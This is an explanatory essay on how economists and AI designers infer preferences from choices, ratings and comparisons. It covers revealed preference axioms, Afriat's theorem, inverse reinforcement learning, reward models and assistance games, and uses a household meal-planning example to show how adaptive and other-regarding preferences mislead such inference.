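# Inferring Human Values from Choices and Approvals, and How Adaptive and Other-Regarding Preferences Mislead It

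## Choices, preferences, welfare and values

Economists and computer scientists often infer what people want from what they do. An economist infers a shopper's ranking of goods from her purchases alone and calls that ranking a revealed preference. An engineer trains a chatbot on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, so that it gives more answers of the kind they prefer. The inference works well when someone chooses for herself, understands her options, and has no important option missing. It can go wrong when she has come to want less because less was available, or when she is choosing for somebody else's sake.

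Suppose a household assistant program plans a family's meals and adjusts the plans to what it observes. The mother, Asha, always takes the smallest plate and gives every meal plan five stars. The program infers that she likes small meals and keeps planning small portions for her.

That may be right, since Asha may have a small appetite. But she may never have had a larger plate to choose. She may have had too little food for so many years that she no longer wants more. Or she may be hungry and leaving the food for her children. Her plate looks the same in all four cases, but the sensible response differs.

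| Why Asha takes the smallest plate | Would she rather have a bigger meal? | Is a small meal good for her? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a small appetite | No | Yes | Small meals, as now |
| There is no larger plate to be had | Quite possibly | Probably not | A larger plate to choose |
| She has learned to want little | No, not any more | Probably not | Hard to say, since she asks for nothing |
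| She leaves food for her children | Yes, if the children had enough | No | More food in the house |

Asha's star rating adds less information than one might hope, because she could be rating the plan for how well it feeds the children, out of politeness, or because it is the best plan anyone has offered her. The same doubt applies to approval in general. Approval here means any favourable verdict that a system takes as data, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a preferred answer or a later endorsement.

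### Four terms

A choice is what a person picks out of her choice set, the options she could have taken. English speakers use the word "preference" loosely. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four meanings: what someone enjoys more, what she judges to be better, whom she favours (as in racial preferences in university admissions), and which option she picks. Hausman argues that economists mostly do, and should, mean a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. From here on, "preference" means such a ranking. Asha might enjoy the larger plate more but still prefer the smaller one because she also considers her children's dinner.

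Some economists avoid appealing to rankings in people's heads and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) records, treat preferences only as summaries of patterns of choice. Under this definition, choice and preference can't differ, but Asha's preferences then add nothing to the record of which plates she takes, and they don't help the assistant understand why she takes them.

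Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. Her values are what she thinks is worth caring about or living by, for reasons she could give.

Any two of a person's choices, preferences, welfare and values can conflict. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into checkmate, choosing a losing move without preferring to lose. A smoker's choice of a cigarette is bad for his welfare. A man who values thrift but buys a jacket on impulse makes a choice that conflicts with his values. A patient who has thought it over and still prefers a herbal tea to the antibiotic that would cure her has a preference that conflicts with her welfare.

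Preferences differ from values more subtly, since people with the same preferences can hold different values. Two diners may both rank lentils above lamb, one for the taste and the other because she thinks it wrong to kill animals. Only their values would help anyone guess which of them might try lamb grown from cells. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason, which makes it a poor guide to options the person has not yet met. The paper also describes someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a prosperous one without political freedoms. If she stays, she may live by her values but have lower welfare.

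### From a plate to a policy

An assistant that bases a plan for the kitchen on Asha's plates makes three inferences, each of which can fail independently: from her choices to her preferences, from her preferences to her welfare, and from her welfare to what the system should promote.

Choices reflect preferences only in combination with beliefs, as Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory*. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who suspects that the apple she is offered is made of wax. Whether she takes it depends on how confident she is of that and how much she would mind ending up with a wax apple, so a refusal need not show that she dislikes apples. Similarly, if Asha believes that the pot is empty, her small plate need not show that she has a small appetite. Choices also have many causes besides considered judgement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a critique of preference-based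 methods, argues that revealed preferences combine values with influences such as impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, with no way to separate them.

Russell gives a partial answer in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). He grants that people make mistakes but proposes an assumption of minimal rationality, which is that people will generally make the right choice when it is obvious. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, she prefers the money, and it would be unreasonable to suppose that she wants the coal and keeps choosing the money by mistake. An observer can start from easy cases like this and move to harder ones. The assumption deals well with mistakes, but it helps much less with Asha, who isn't making one. Taking the smallest plate is an easy decision that she makes every day, and the assistant misinterprets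 it because it is wrong about her options or her reasons.

Even if the assistant has Asha's preferences right, it can infer her welfare from them only if she is a good judge of what is good for her and ranks meals with her own good in mind. Fumagalli quotes the first condition from the literature in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. The second often fails, because people also rank options with other people, justice or tradition in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference therefore cannot be tied closely to both choice and welfare. If Asha's preferences include everything that moves her to act, they include her concern for her children, and satisfying them may leave her hungry. But preferences limited to what is good for her would no longer explain which plate she takes. Fanciullo accordingly argues, in *On Sense and Preference*,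 that welfare economists have been using "preference" in two senses, one closely linked only to choice and the other only to welfare.

Much also depends on what welfare is, and the encyclopedia sets out three views. On a material view, welfare consists of food, shelter, healthcare and the like, so Asha is badly off if she is underfed, whatever she thinks about it. On a wish-based view, she does well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so if she has learned to want little, she can do well with little. On a view that identifies welfare with a state of mind, such as happiness, she also does well if she feels content, and critics of the view object to this implication.

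A person's choices can fail to reveal her welfare even if she is perfectly rational. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, however much data an observer collects. They reason that happiness may depend on the choice set as well as on the thing chosen. Suppose a dieter's happiness is 3 when an apple is the only snack in the house. If there is also candy, her happiness is 2 when she eats the candy and 1 when she eats the apple while thinking about the candy. When both are available she rationally takes the candy, yet she would be happier in a house without any. Her choices within either house do not reveal this. Asking her to choose between the houses may not help, because some people feel weak if they remove the candy themselves and so never do it, though they would be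 glad if someone else had.

Kőszegi and Rabin want economists to keep using choices to study welfare. They think the extra assumptions this requires are often harmless, but ask economists to state them openly and to use other evidence as well, such as measures of happiness. For the assistant, the extra assumption is that a woman who always takes a small plate does as well in a home with small plates as she would anywhere else. Nobody should call that assumption harmless without checking how much food there is.

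Even complete knowledge of Asha's welfare would not settle what the assistant should do, because a larger plate for her means smaller ones for her children, who eat from the same pot. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) illustrates the general point with theft in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal. A system that serves people's interests still needs principles for deciding whose interests count and how to weigh one person's claims against another's. Gabriel holds that no amount of data about behaviour can supply these principles, because what people do and believe does not settle what anyone ought to do.

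### Why designers start from behaviour

Choices and approvals are appealing as evidence of values, despite the many ways they can mislead, partly because they are plentiful. In the podcast interview, Russell counts as behaviour everything that people do and have done, including every book, film and broadcast, since all of these contain some evidence of what people want. Such evidence is also easy to collect. Software can log which plate Asha takes, and she can give a star rating with a tap on a screen. Gabriel adds that welfare economists have studied revealed preferences closely, and that a system sensitive to them can respond to people in real time without waiting for instructions. However, behaviour is informative only about choices that people actually face, so it reveals less about rare situations such as emergencies, which may matter most.

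A further attraction is moral. Critics used to ask Russell whose values he planned to install in machines, and what gave him the right. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints Russell's reply, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, that installing values is the mistake to avoid. Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer. He speaks of preferences because "values" suggests moral judgement, whereas the technical notion covers how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise".

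The book condenses the proposal into three principles, which Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, later restated:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

The uncertainty is a safety measure, because it gives the machine a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. A machine certain of its objective would have no such reason. Russell counts commands, requests, permissions and inaction as behaviour in the third principle, along with choices. He takes preferences to be between complete futures, so Asha's would cover her children's lives as well as her own dinner.

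An assistant built this way would do better than the one in the story. It would consider several explanations for the small plate, and it might ask Asha about it. If she is feeding her children, a truthful answer would lead it to look for more food. The first principle also lets a designer leave welfare out of the chain. The machine then helps people get what they prefer, and whether that is good for them is their own business. Respect for people is a strong reason to take this approach, but it does little for Asha if she has learned to want little, because she will say that the small plate is fine and mean it.

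The designer's values still have some influence when a system learns from behaviour. Gabriel points out that someone has to decide whose behaviour to learn from, and whether to include people whose conduct is plainly unethical. Russell lists acting for several people at once and dealing with preferences that change over time as unsolved problems.

### What a system could aim at

Gabriel separates six possible targets for an AI system that serves a person. In Asha's kitchen they come out as follows.

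- Instructions: the assistant serves exactly what Asha orders, to the letter.
- Expressed intentions: it serves what she meant by the order.
- Revealed preferences: it goes by what her behaviour shows that she prefers, which is where the small plates come in.
- Informed preferences or desires: it serves what she would want if she were rational and well informed.
- Interest or well-being: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
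- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and raises three objections to revealed preferences. First, people prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction, steep discounting of the future or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, people have preferences about how others behave, for example in their sex lives, and sometimes want others to suffer. A system that counts such preferences automatically may restrict the freedom or happiness of the people they concern. Third, people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone from more fortunate circumstances.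 A system that serves preferences formed in this way may perpetuate that deprivation.

The objection about other people's conduct is narrower than it needs to be, because it covers only preferences that would hurt or constrain others. Asha's preference that her children eat does neither, but it still misleads the assistant in a way that could harm Asha herself.

Researchers working to align AI with human values rarely make these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described the term "values". Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 91% did not specify which group's values were at issue.

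Smart and colleagues' sampling method favoured papers that talk about preferences. They began with four influential papers from the literature on training language models and other systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those that took values as a central concern. The headline figure is also less reliable than it looks. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value. Their kappa score, which discounts agreement by luck and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. On whether a paper worked with preferences or principles, they agreed about 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47.

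Some papers deliberately set aside philosophical questions about values. Smart and colleagues quote one that explicitly assumes that aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe doesn't require solving the hard ones first. Another, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledges that its method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values more broadly.

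## How economics infers preferences from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed removing utility from the theory of what people buy. Most economists doubted that anyone could measure utility, and he wanted to start from something observable. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists set out to do without preferences and utility but ended up with tools for calculating utility functions from records of purchases. A utility function gives each bundle of goods a number, which is higher for bundles the person ranks higher.

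The tools rest on the inference that if a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she ranks the bundle she bought at least as high. If the other bundle would have left her with money to spare, she ranks her purchase strictly higher, because she could have had the other bundle and something more.

### Checking purchases for contradictions

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions between two purchases. Suppose a shopper buys bundle x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, and write p·y for what y costs at prices p. The axiom is then:

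if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y.

In words, if she could have afforded y when she bought x, then x must have been too expensive for her when she bought y.

Take a shopper who has 8 to spend on rice and beans, and write her bundles as (bags of rice, bags of beans).

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | She buys | It costs | The other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 1 | 2 | (0,4) | 8 | 4 |
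| Second trip | 2 | 1 | (4,0) | 8 | 4 |

On the first trip she could have bought four bags of rice for half her money and added two bags of beans. She bought four bags of beans instead, so she must rank (0,4) above (4,0). On the second trip she did the reverse, so she must rank (4,0) above (0,4). If she always prefers more food to less, no stable ranking fits both purchases. Without that assumption, any record of purchases fits, because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a shopper who doesn't care what she gets could buy anything.

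The shopper may be choosing sensibly. She may have had plenty of rice at home on the first trip, or she may judge quality by price and buy whichever food costs more. Under the axiom, her choices show only that no single ranking of these bundles held on both days.

Comparing purchases two at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose someone has 2 to spend on a bag of fruit each day, and prices change as follows.

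| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apples |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | Bananas |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | Cherries |

No two of these purchases conflict. She took apples when she could have had bananas, but when she took bananas the apples were too expensive. Yet she ranks apples above bananas, bananas above cherries, and cherries above apples. People's choices can therefore satisfy the weak axiom even when they are not maximising any utility function. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) examines this case.

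Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with a strong axiom that rules out circles of any length. Economists now mostly use a slightly looser version, which Hal Varian named the generalised axiom of revealed preference in 1982. It allows for ties, so a shopper may buy different bundles on different days because she likes them equally. If she buys bundles x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, no selection of her purchases, in any order, may satisfy

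p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, p₂·x₃ ≤ p₂·x₂, …, and finally pₙ·x₁ < pₙ·xₙ.

She bought each bundle in the chain when she could have afforded the next one. When she bought the last bundle, she could have bought the first instead and had money left over.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy the generalised axiom, since otherwise some bundle would need a higher utility than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function explains all of it, meaning that each purchase has at least as high a utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded that day. At least one such function is continuous, strictly increasing (more of any good is better) and concave (roughly, each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before).

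The proof also shows how to build the function. As Dziewulski and colleagues set it out, the economist looks for a utility number uᵢ for each purchase and a positive number λᵢ, which acts as the value of an extra unit of money on that day. For every pair of purchases, these numbers must satisfy

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Whenever the record passes the test, a computer can quickly find the numbers uᵢ and λᵢ by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ).

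Suppose the shopper had bought (4,2) on the first trip and (2,4) on the second. Each bundle costs 8 on the day she bought it and would have cost 10 on the other day, so her choices don't contradict each other. Setting both utility numbers to 0 and both values of money to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of r bags of rice and b bags of beans is then the smaller of r + 2b − 8 and 2r + b − 8. Both purchases score 0, and nothing else she could have afforded scores higher.

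But multiplying r by b explains the same two purchases equally well. The two functions differ in how they rank bundles she could not afford on either trip. The first ranks (8,1) above (3,3), and the second reverses that order. Economists would say her ranking of these bundles is not identifiable, because both functions fit her purchases. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function fits her choices, but usually many do, and the record of her purchases isn't enough to determine which is hers.

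A well-behaved function also doesn't show that the shopper's own ranking is well behaved. If a finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets fits some ranking in which every bundle has a slightly better one nearby, it also fits a continuous, increasing and concave function. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that such a weak condition on the data yields a function with much stronger properties. This is possible because such a list can never be evidence against those properties.

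A single contradiction is enough to fail the test, so economists also measure how inconsistent a record is. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which adapts Afriat's theorem to evaluation without labelled answers, describes one such measure, the critical cost efficiency index. An economist calculates it by multiplying every budget by a fraction e when working out what the shopper could have afforded, then finding the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. A consistent record has an index of 1. The shopper who bought (0,4) and then (4,0) has an index of 0.5, because with half the money she could only just have afforded the bundle she turned down. A record that narrowly fails the test can also have an index of 1, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget.

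### What a consistent record shows

A shopper who passes the test chooses as if she were following a stable ranking, but she may still choose badly. For example, a man who spends his wages on whisky before food, whatever the prices, can get a perfect score. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this is possible because revealed preference theory defines consistency by the choices alone, without reference to the motives behind them.

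The test also becomes easier to pass as a person's options shrink. Two purchases can contradict each other only if the shopper could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other. If Asha's kitchen has only one size of plate, she can never contradict herself, so her consistency is no evidence of her appetite. Adaptation may be just as hard to detect. Someone's earlier and later choices may conflict while she is coming to want less, but once she has settled into wanting little, she chooses as consistently as anyone else.

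None of this matters to an economist who only wants to predict purchases. In a passage that Beck quotes, Bernheim and Rangel describe the usual procedure as estimating a utility function from observed choices and using it to infer what people would choose in other situations. Consistent choices help with this. Treating the same function as a measure of how well off people are is a further step. Behavioural welfare economics, including Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), tries to take that step even when choices don't fit the standard model.

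### Whether a preference is more than a pattern of choices

Some economists think economics doesn't need to study what lies behind people's choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, are the best-known defenders of this view. In a later version of the paper, they wrote that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach.

There is a good argument for judging economic models only by the choices they predict. Suppose that two economists explain why people save, one by patience and the other by fear of poverty. If the explanations predict different choices, economists can test them against data about choices. If they predict the same choices, the difference doesn't matter to economics, because its purpose is to explain choices. Brain scans and questionnaires may give economists ideas, but they can't confirm or refute a model that is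 only about what people choose. This approach also lets economists use one theory for people who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how anyone decides.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose defence Beck examines, adds that the preferences in economic models don't look much like states of mind. Someone might drink coffee most days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves. To make her choices consistent, an economist must attribute to her a ranking of options such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". People seldom form such detailed attitudes before choosing a drink. Thoma thinks it is simpler to treat the ranking as a summary of behaviour.

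Critics reply that a choice depends on more than how someone ranks the options. In a classic statement of this objection, Sen (1973) argues in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people can choose the same thing for different reasons, including politeness, so the choice alone does not establish what they prefer. The axioms are also hard to justify without considering what the shopper wants. Buying beans one week and rice the next is a contradiction only if we assume she was trying to get the better bundle both times.

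Hausman objects that an observer has to know what people believe they are choosing, as with the apple that might be wax. An observer who knows about a mistaken belief can even use it to infer what someone prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. After a coin has come up heads six times in a row, a man arranges to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails he arranges the opposite. If he believes that a run of one side makes the other more likely, he evidently prefers blueberries, but if he simply enjoys betting on a change, his choices don't show which berry he prefers.

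In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman uses game theory to argue that economists need preferences over things that nobody can choose. When two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, each may want the other to give way. Neither can choose that outcome, since it depends on the other driver, but an economist can't describe the situation without including it in the drivers' preference rankings. Hausman thinks that defenders of revealed preference have confused the reasonable demand that economic theories be testable with an unreasonable ban on mentioning anything unobservable. *How mindless is standard economics really?* (2009) reaches a related conclusion from within economics, that standard theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

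Defenders can try to include the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options. In Thoma's version, the economist describes each option as the chooser sees it, including every feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. The theory can still leave out her motives, but this is a considerable concession. Asha can see whether her children have eaten, and that may change which plate she takes. An observer who follows Thoma's rule would have to find that out before concluding that she prefers small plates.

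Beck uses the coffee drinker to argue that preferences should be more than summaries. Suppose an observer sees her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises those days perfectly, and someone who wants only a summary has no reason to reject it. But it is already wrong about how she decides, and it will predict the wrong drink on the morning of her next meeting. Beck proposes to identify a preference with whatever process in a person selects the option, whether or not the person is aware of it. Economists could then ignore the details of that process, as Thoma wants, and still use preferences to explain choices, which a summary of choices can't do.

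For an assistant like Asha's, the critics have the stronger argument. Gul and Pesendorfer can set aside explanations that predict the same choices because they want only to explain choices. But the assistant has to decide what to cook, which depends on why Asha takes the small plate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not followed Samuelson in defining preferences by choices either, and Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". The axioms and Afriat's theorem still hold without that definition, and choices can still be excellent evidence of preferences.

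### Past choices against written instructions

A recent experiment shows how good that evidence can be. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared people's choices with their own descriptions of what they wanted. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, with real money at stake, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had only the person's earlier choices, and a second had only the instructions.

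The analysis covered 267 people. It excluded six whose instructions were useless, such as one who wrote only "select A", which if anything should have improved the accuracy of the agent with the instructions. That agent predicted 71% of later choices correctly, while the agent with the person's earlier choices predicted 74%. The gap is statistically solid but small, and an agent with no information about the person predicted 65%.

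Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder or more revealing questions. With two choices from easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent reached only 68%.

The instructions fell short mainly because people found it hard to describe their attitude to risk. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. The gap between the two agents was widest for people whose choices departed from standard theory. According to that theory, someone who prefers a sure prize to a four-in-five chance of a bigger one should also prefer a one-in-four chance of the smaller prize to a one-in-five chance of the bigger one, because both chances have been divided by four. Many people switch to the bigger prize instead. Among participants who never switched this way, the two agents did about equally well.

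The results also varied a good deal between people. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants had little idea which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick an agent, 56% of those who had a better-performing agent picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Designers therefore can't safely let users decide which kind of evidence a system should rely on. A system given both must still choose which to follow when they conflict. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

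These results favour choice data in a setting that suits it. The gambles were private, both options were visible, and nobody else could lose from the decision. Agents were also judged against the same person's later choices, so an agent scored well by repeating her habits, good or bad. Ellis and Huang note that the comparison would be harder to interpret where people act on impulse or try to look good, because it would be unclear which of their preferences an agent ought to match.

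An assistant with a record of the plates Asha takes in her kitchen would predict tomorrow's plate almost perfectly, whatever her reason for taking it. Written instructions might not let it predict any better. But if she wrote "make sure the children have enough first", the assistant would learn something it could not have worked out from the plates.

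## How machines learn rewards from behaviour, comparisons and ratings

People do many things at home for the sake of a later result. If Asha soaks beans on Sunday night, she probably isn't doing it for fun, and an assistant has to work out what she is doing it for. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse task, the program starts from someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

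### From actions to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell laid the groundwork in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They treat a person's situation as a set of states, with actions she can take in each and a probability that each action leads to each next state. Her policy is the rule that fixes what she does in every state. In the notation now common, the value of taking action a in state s is

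Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV,

where R is her reward function, V is the value she can expect from the next state onwards if she keeps to her policy, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Her policy is optimal if, in every state, the action she takes has at least as high a Q as any other. An observer who assumes that she acts optimally can therefore turn each action into an inequality and keep the reward functions that satisfy them all.

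Suppose that soaking beans gives Asha a reward of −1, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, and that without beans Monday's dinner is bread, worth 0. If a bean dinner is worth x and she soaks the beans, then 0.9x − 1 is at least 0, so x is at least 1.11, but it could be 2 or 200. If the observer doesn't know the reward for soaking either, a reward function that gives 0 to everything also fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among the functions that fit, but it adds no evidence about what Asha values.

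A single lapse also causes trouble. If Asha forgets the beans one Sunday, the only reward functions that make both Sundays optimal are those on which she doesn't care either way. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for one reward function with a probability for each. The observer starts with prior probabilities and updates them after every action. For this she needs to know how likely a person is to choose an inferior option, and the usual answer is the Boltzmann formula:

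P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

Here C is the choice set, c is the option the person picks, r(c) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The coefficient β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. Someone who follows the formula is called Boltzmann-rational. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula on the grounds that it adds the fewest further assumptions when an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average.

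Suppose the assistant thinks Asha is equally likely to like small plates (reward 1 for small, 0 for large) or large ones (the reverse), and takes β to be 1. She would then take a small plate 73% of the time if she likes small ones and 27% of the time if she likes large ones. Seeing her take one small plate raises the assistant's confidence that she likes them from 50% to 73%, and seeing her take three raises it to 95%. But if the kitchen has no large plates, she will take a small one whichever size she likes, so the assistant should learn nothing about her preference.

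Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied a similar idea to whole sequences of decisions in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many patterns of behaviour may match the averages in the data, such as how much of a driver's route is motorway. Their method picks the pattern with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, her route to a known destination, and her destination from the first part of a trip. A later version of the method accounts for people not being able to see the future when they choose. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse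 Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call this version the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

These methods tolerate random mistakes but do much worse with regular ones, because a mistake that someone makes every day looks just like a preference.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

Few people could write an ideal answer to every question that a chatbot receives, but most can say which of two answers is better. Engineers turn such comparisons into rewards with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1:

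P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 4 to 1, so the reward of A exceeds that of B by ln 4, or about 1.39. If 80% also prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 2 ln 4, or about 2.77, and the formula predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. The gap of 1.39 doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. It would be the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose it four times in five, or if four people in five loved A and the fifth hated it.

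Engineers can't collect votes on each of millions of possible answers, so they train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text, to score answers that were not in its training data. For each comparison, the training procedure calculates a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. The penalty is 0.22 if the preferred answer scores 1.39 higher than the other, and 1.61 if it scores 1.39 lower. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty.

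In a further stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those people compared.

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on these methods, lists several ways in which real preferences violate the methods' assumptions. People's preferences drift while they label, depend on how a question is framed, and have many dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number. Preferences can also be circular, like those of the shopper who bought a different fruit each day. If 80% of people shared each of her three preferences, the best-fitting rewards for the three fruits would be equal, and the reward model would predict an even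 split for every pair.

Lambert also reports that almost all developers in 2026 trained on pairs of answers, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and kept ratings of single answers as supplementary information. The pairs came from paid labellers and from users of live products. ChatGPT, for instance, has shown users two answers side by side. Many products also collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A program can also create pairs without a human judge, by matching a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one, or an answer that obeys an instruction to use only lower-case letters with one that ignores it.

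The way companies collect comparisons affects the result. An early scale used by Anthropic had eight points and no midpoint, so labellers had to favour one answer even if they saw no difference. Companies seldom publish their comparisons or their instructions to labellers, so outsiders can rarely check such details. This makes it hard to establish whether a finished model reflects what labellers preferred, let alone what its users value.

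### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and even switching the machine off can all fit the Boltzmann formula. For each, a designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the machine behaviour each option stands for. For a household assistant, these might be as follows.

| What Asha does | Her options | What each option stands for |
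|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two meal plans | The two plans | The plan itself |
| Cooks while the assistant watches | Every way she could have cooked | That way of cooking |
| Switches the assistant off | Off, or leaving it alone | Stopping at once, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Everything she might have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Up or down | Up: what the assistant did. Down: what she expected it to do |

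A machine can learn more from some feedback by considering the options people passed over. A robot that stands still obeys the order "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Likewise, a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that a small correction would not have fixed its plan. A machine can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided that they are independent given the reward. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

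The last row of the table matters most for Asha. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how it performed relative to their expectations. If star ratings work the same way, her five stars show that the meal plan was at least as good as she expected. Someone who expects thin soup may give full marks to slightly thicker soup. An assistant can't convert the stars into a reward for the meal plan without knowing what she expected.

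The framework also makes the designer's assumptions easy to see, though they may still be wrong. One such assumption is the list of ways Asha could have cooked. The assistant isn't given this list, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can lead to worse inferences about reward.

### Machines that stay uncertain

In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside the person while it learns, whereas in the methods described so far it only observes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines what is rewarding. Both know the prior probabilities of the possible values of θ. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the two share a goal because the system is there to act on the person's behalf.

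The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any separate instruction. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games. In the solutions to the larger problems, the human teaches, and the robot does better because it interprets her actions as teaching.

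This only works if the assistant is right about what Asha is doing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that an assistant's change of belief depends on the person's entire strategy as well as on the action it sees. If Asha knows that the assistant is learning from her plates, she might take a large one once just to show that she would like more. An assistant that thinks she is simply eating would treat the large plate as an exception to her usual small ones.

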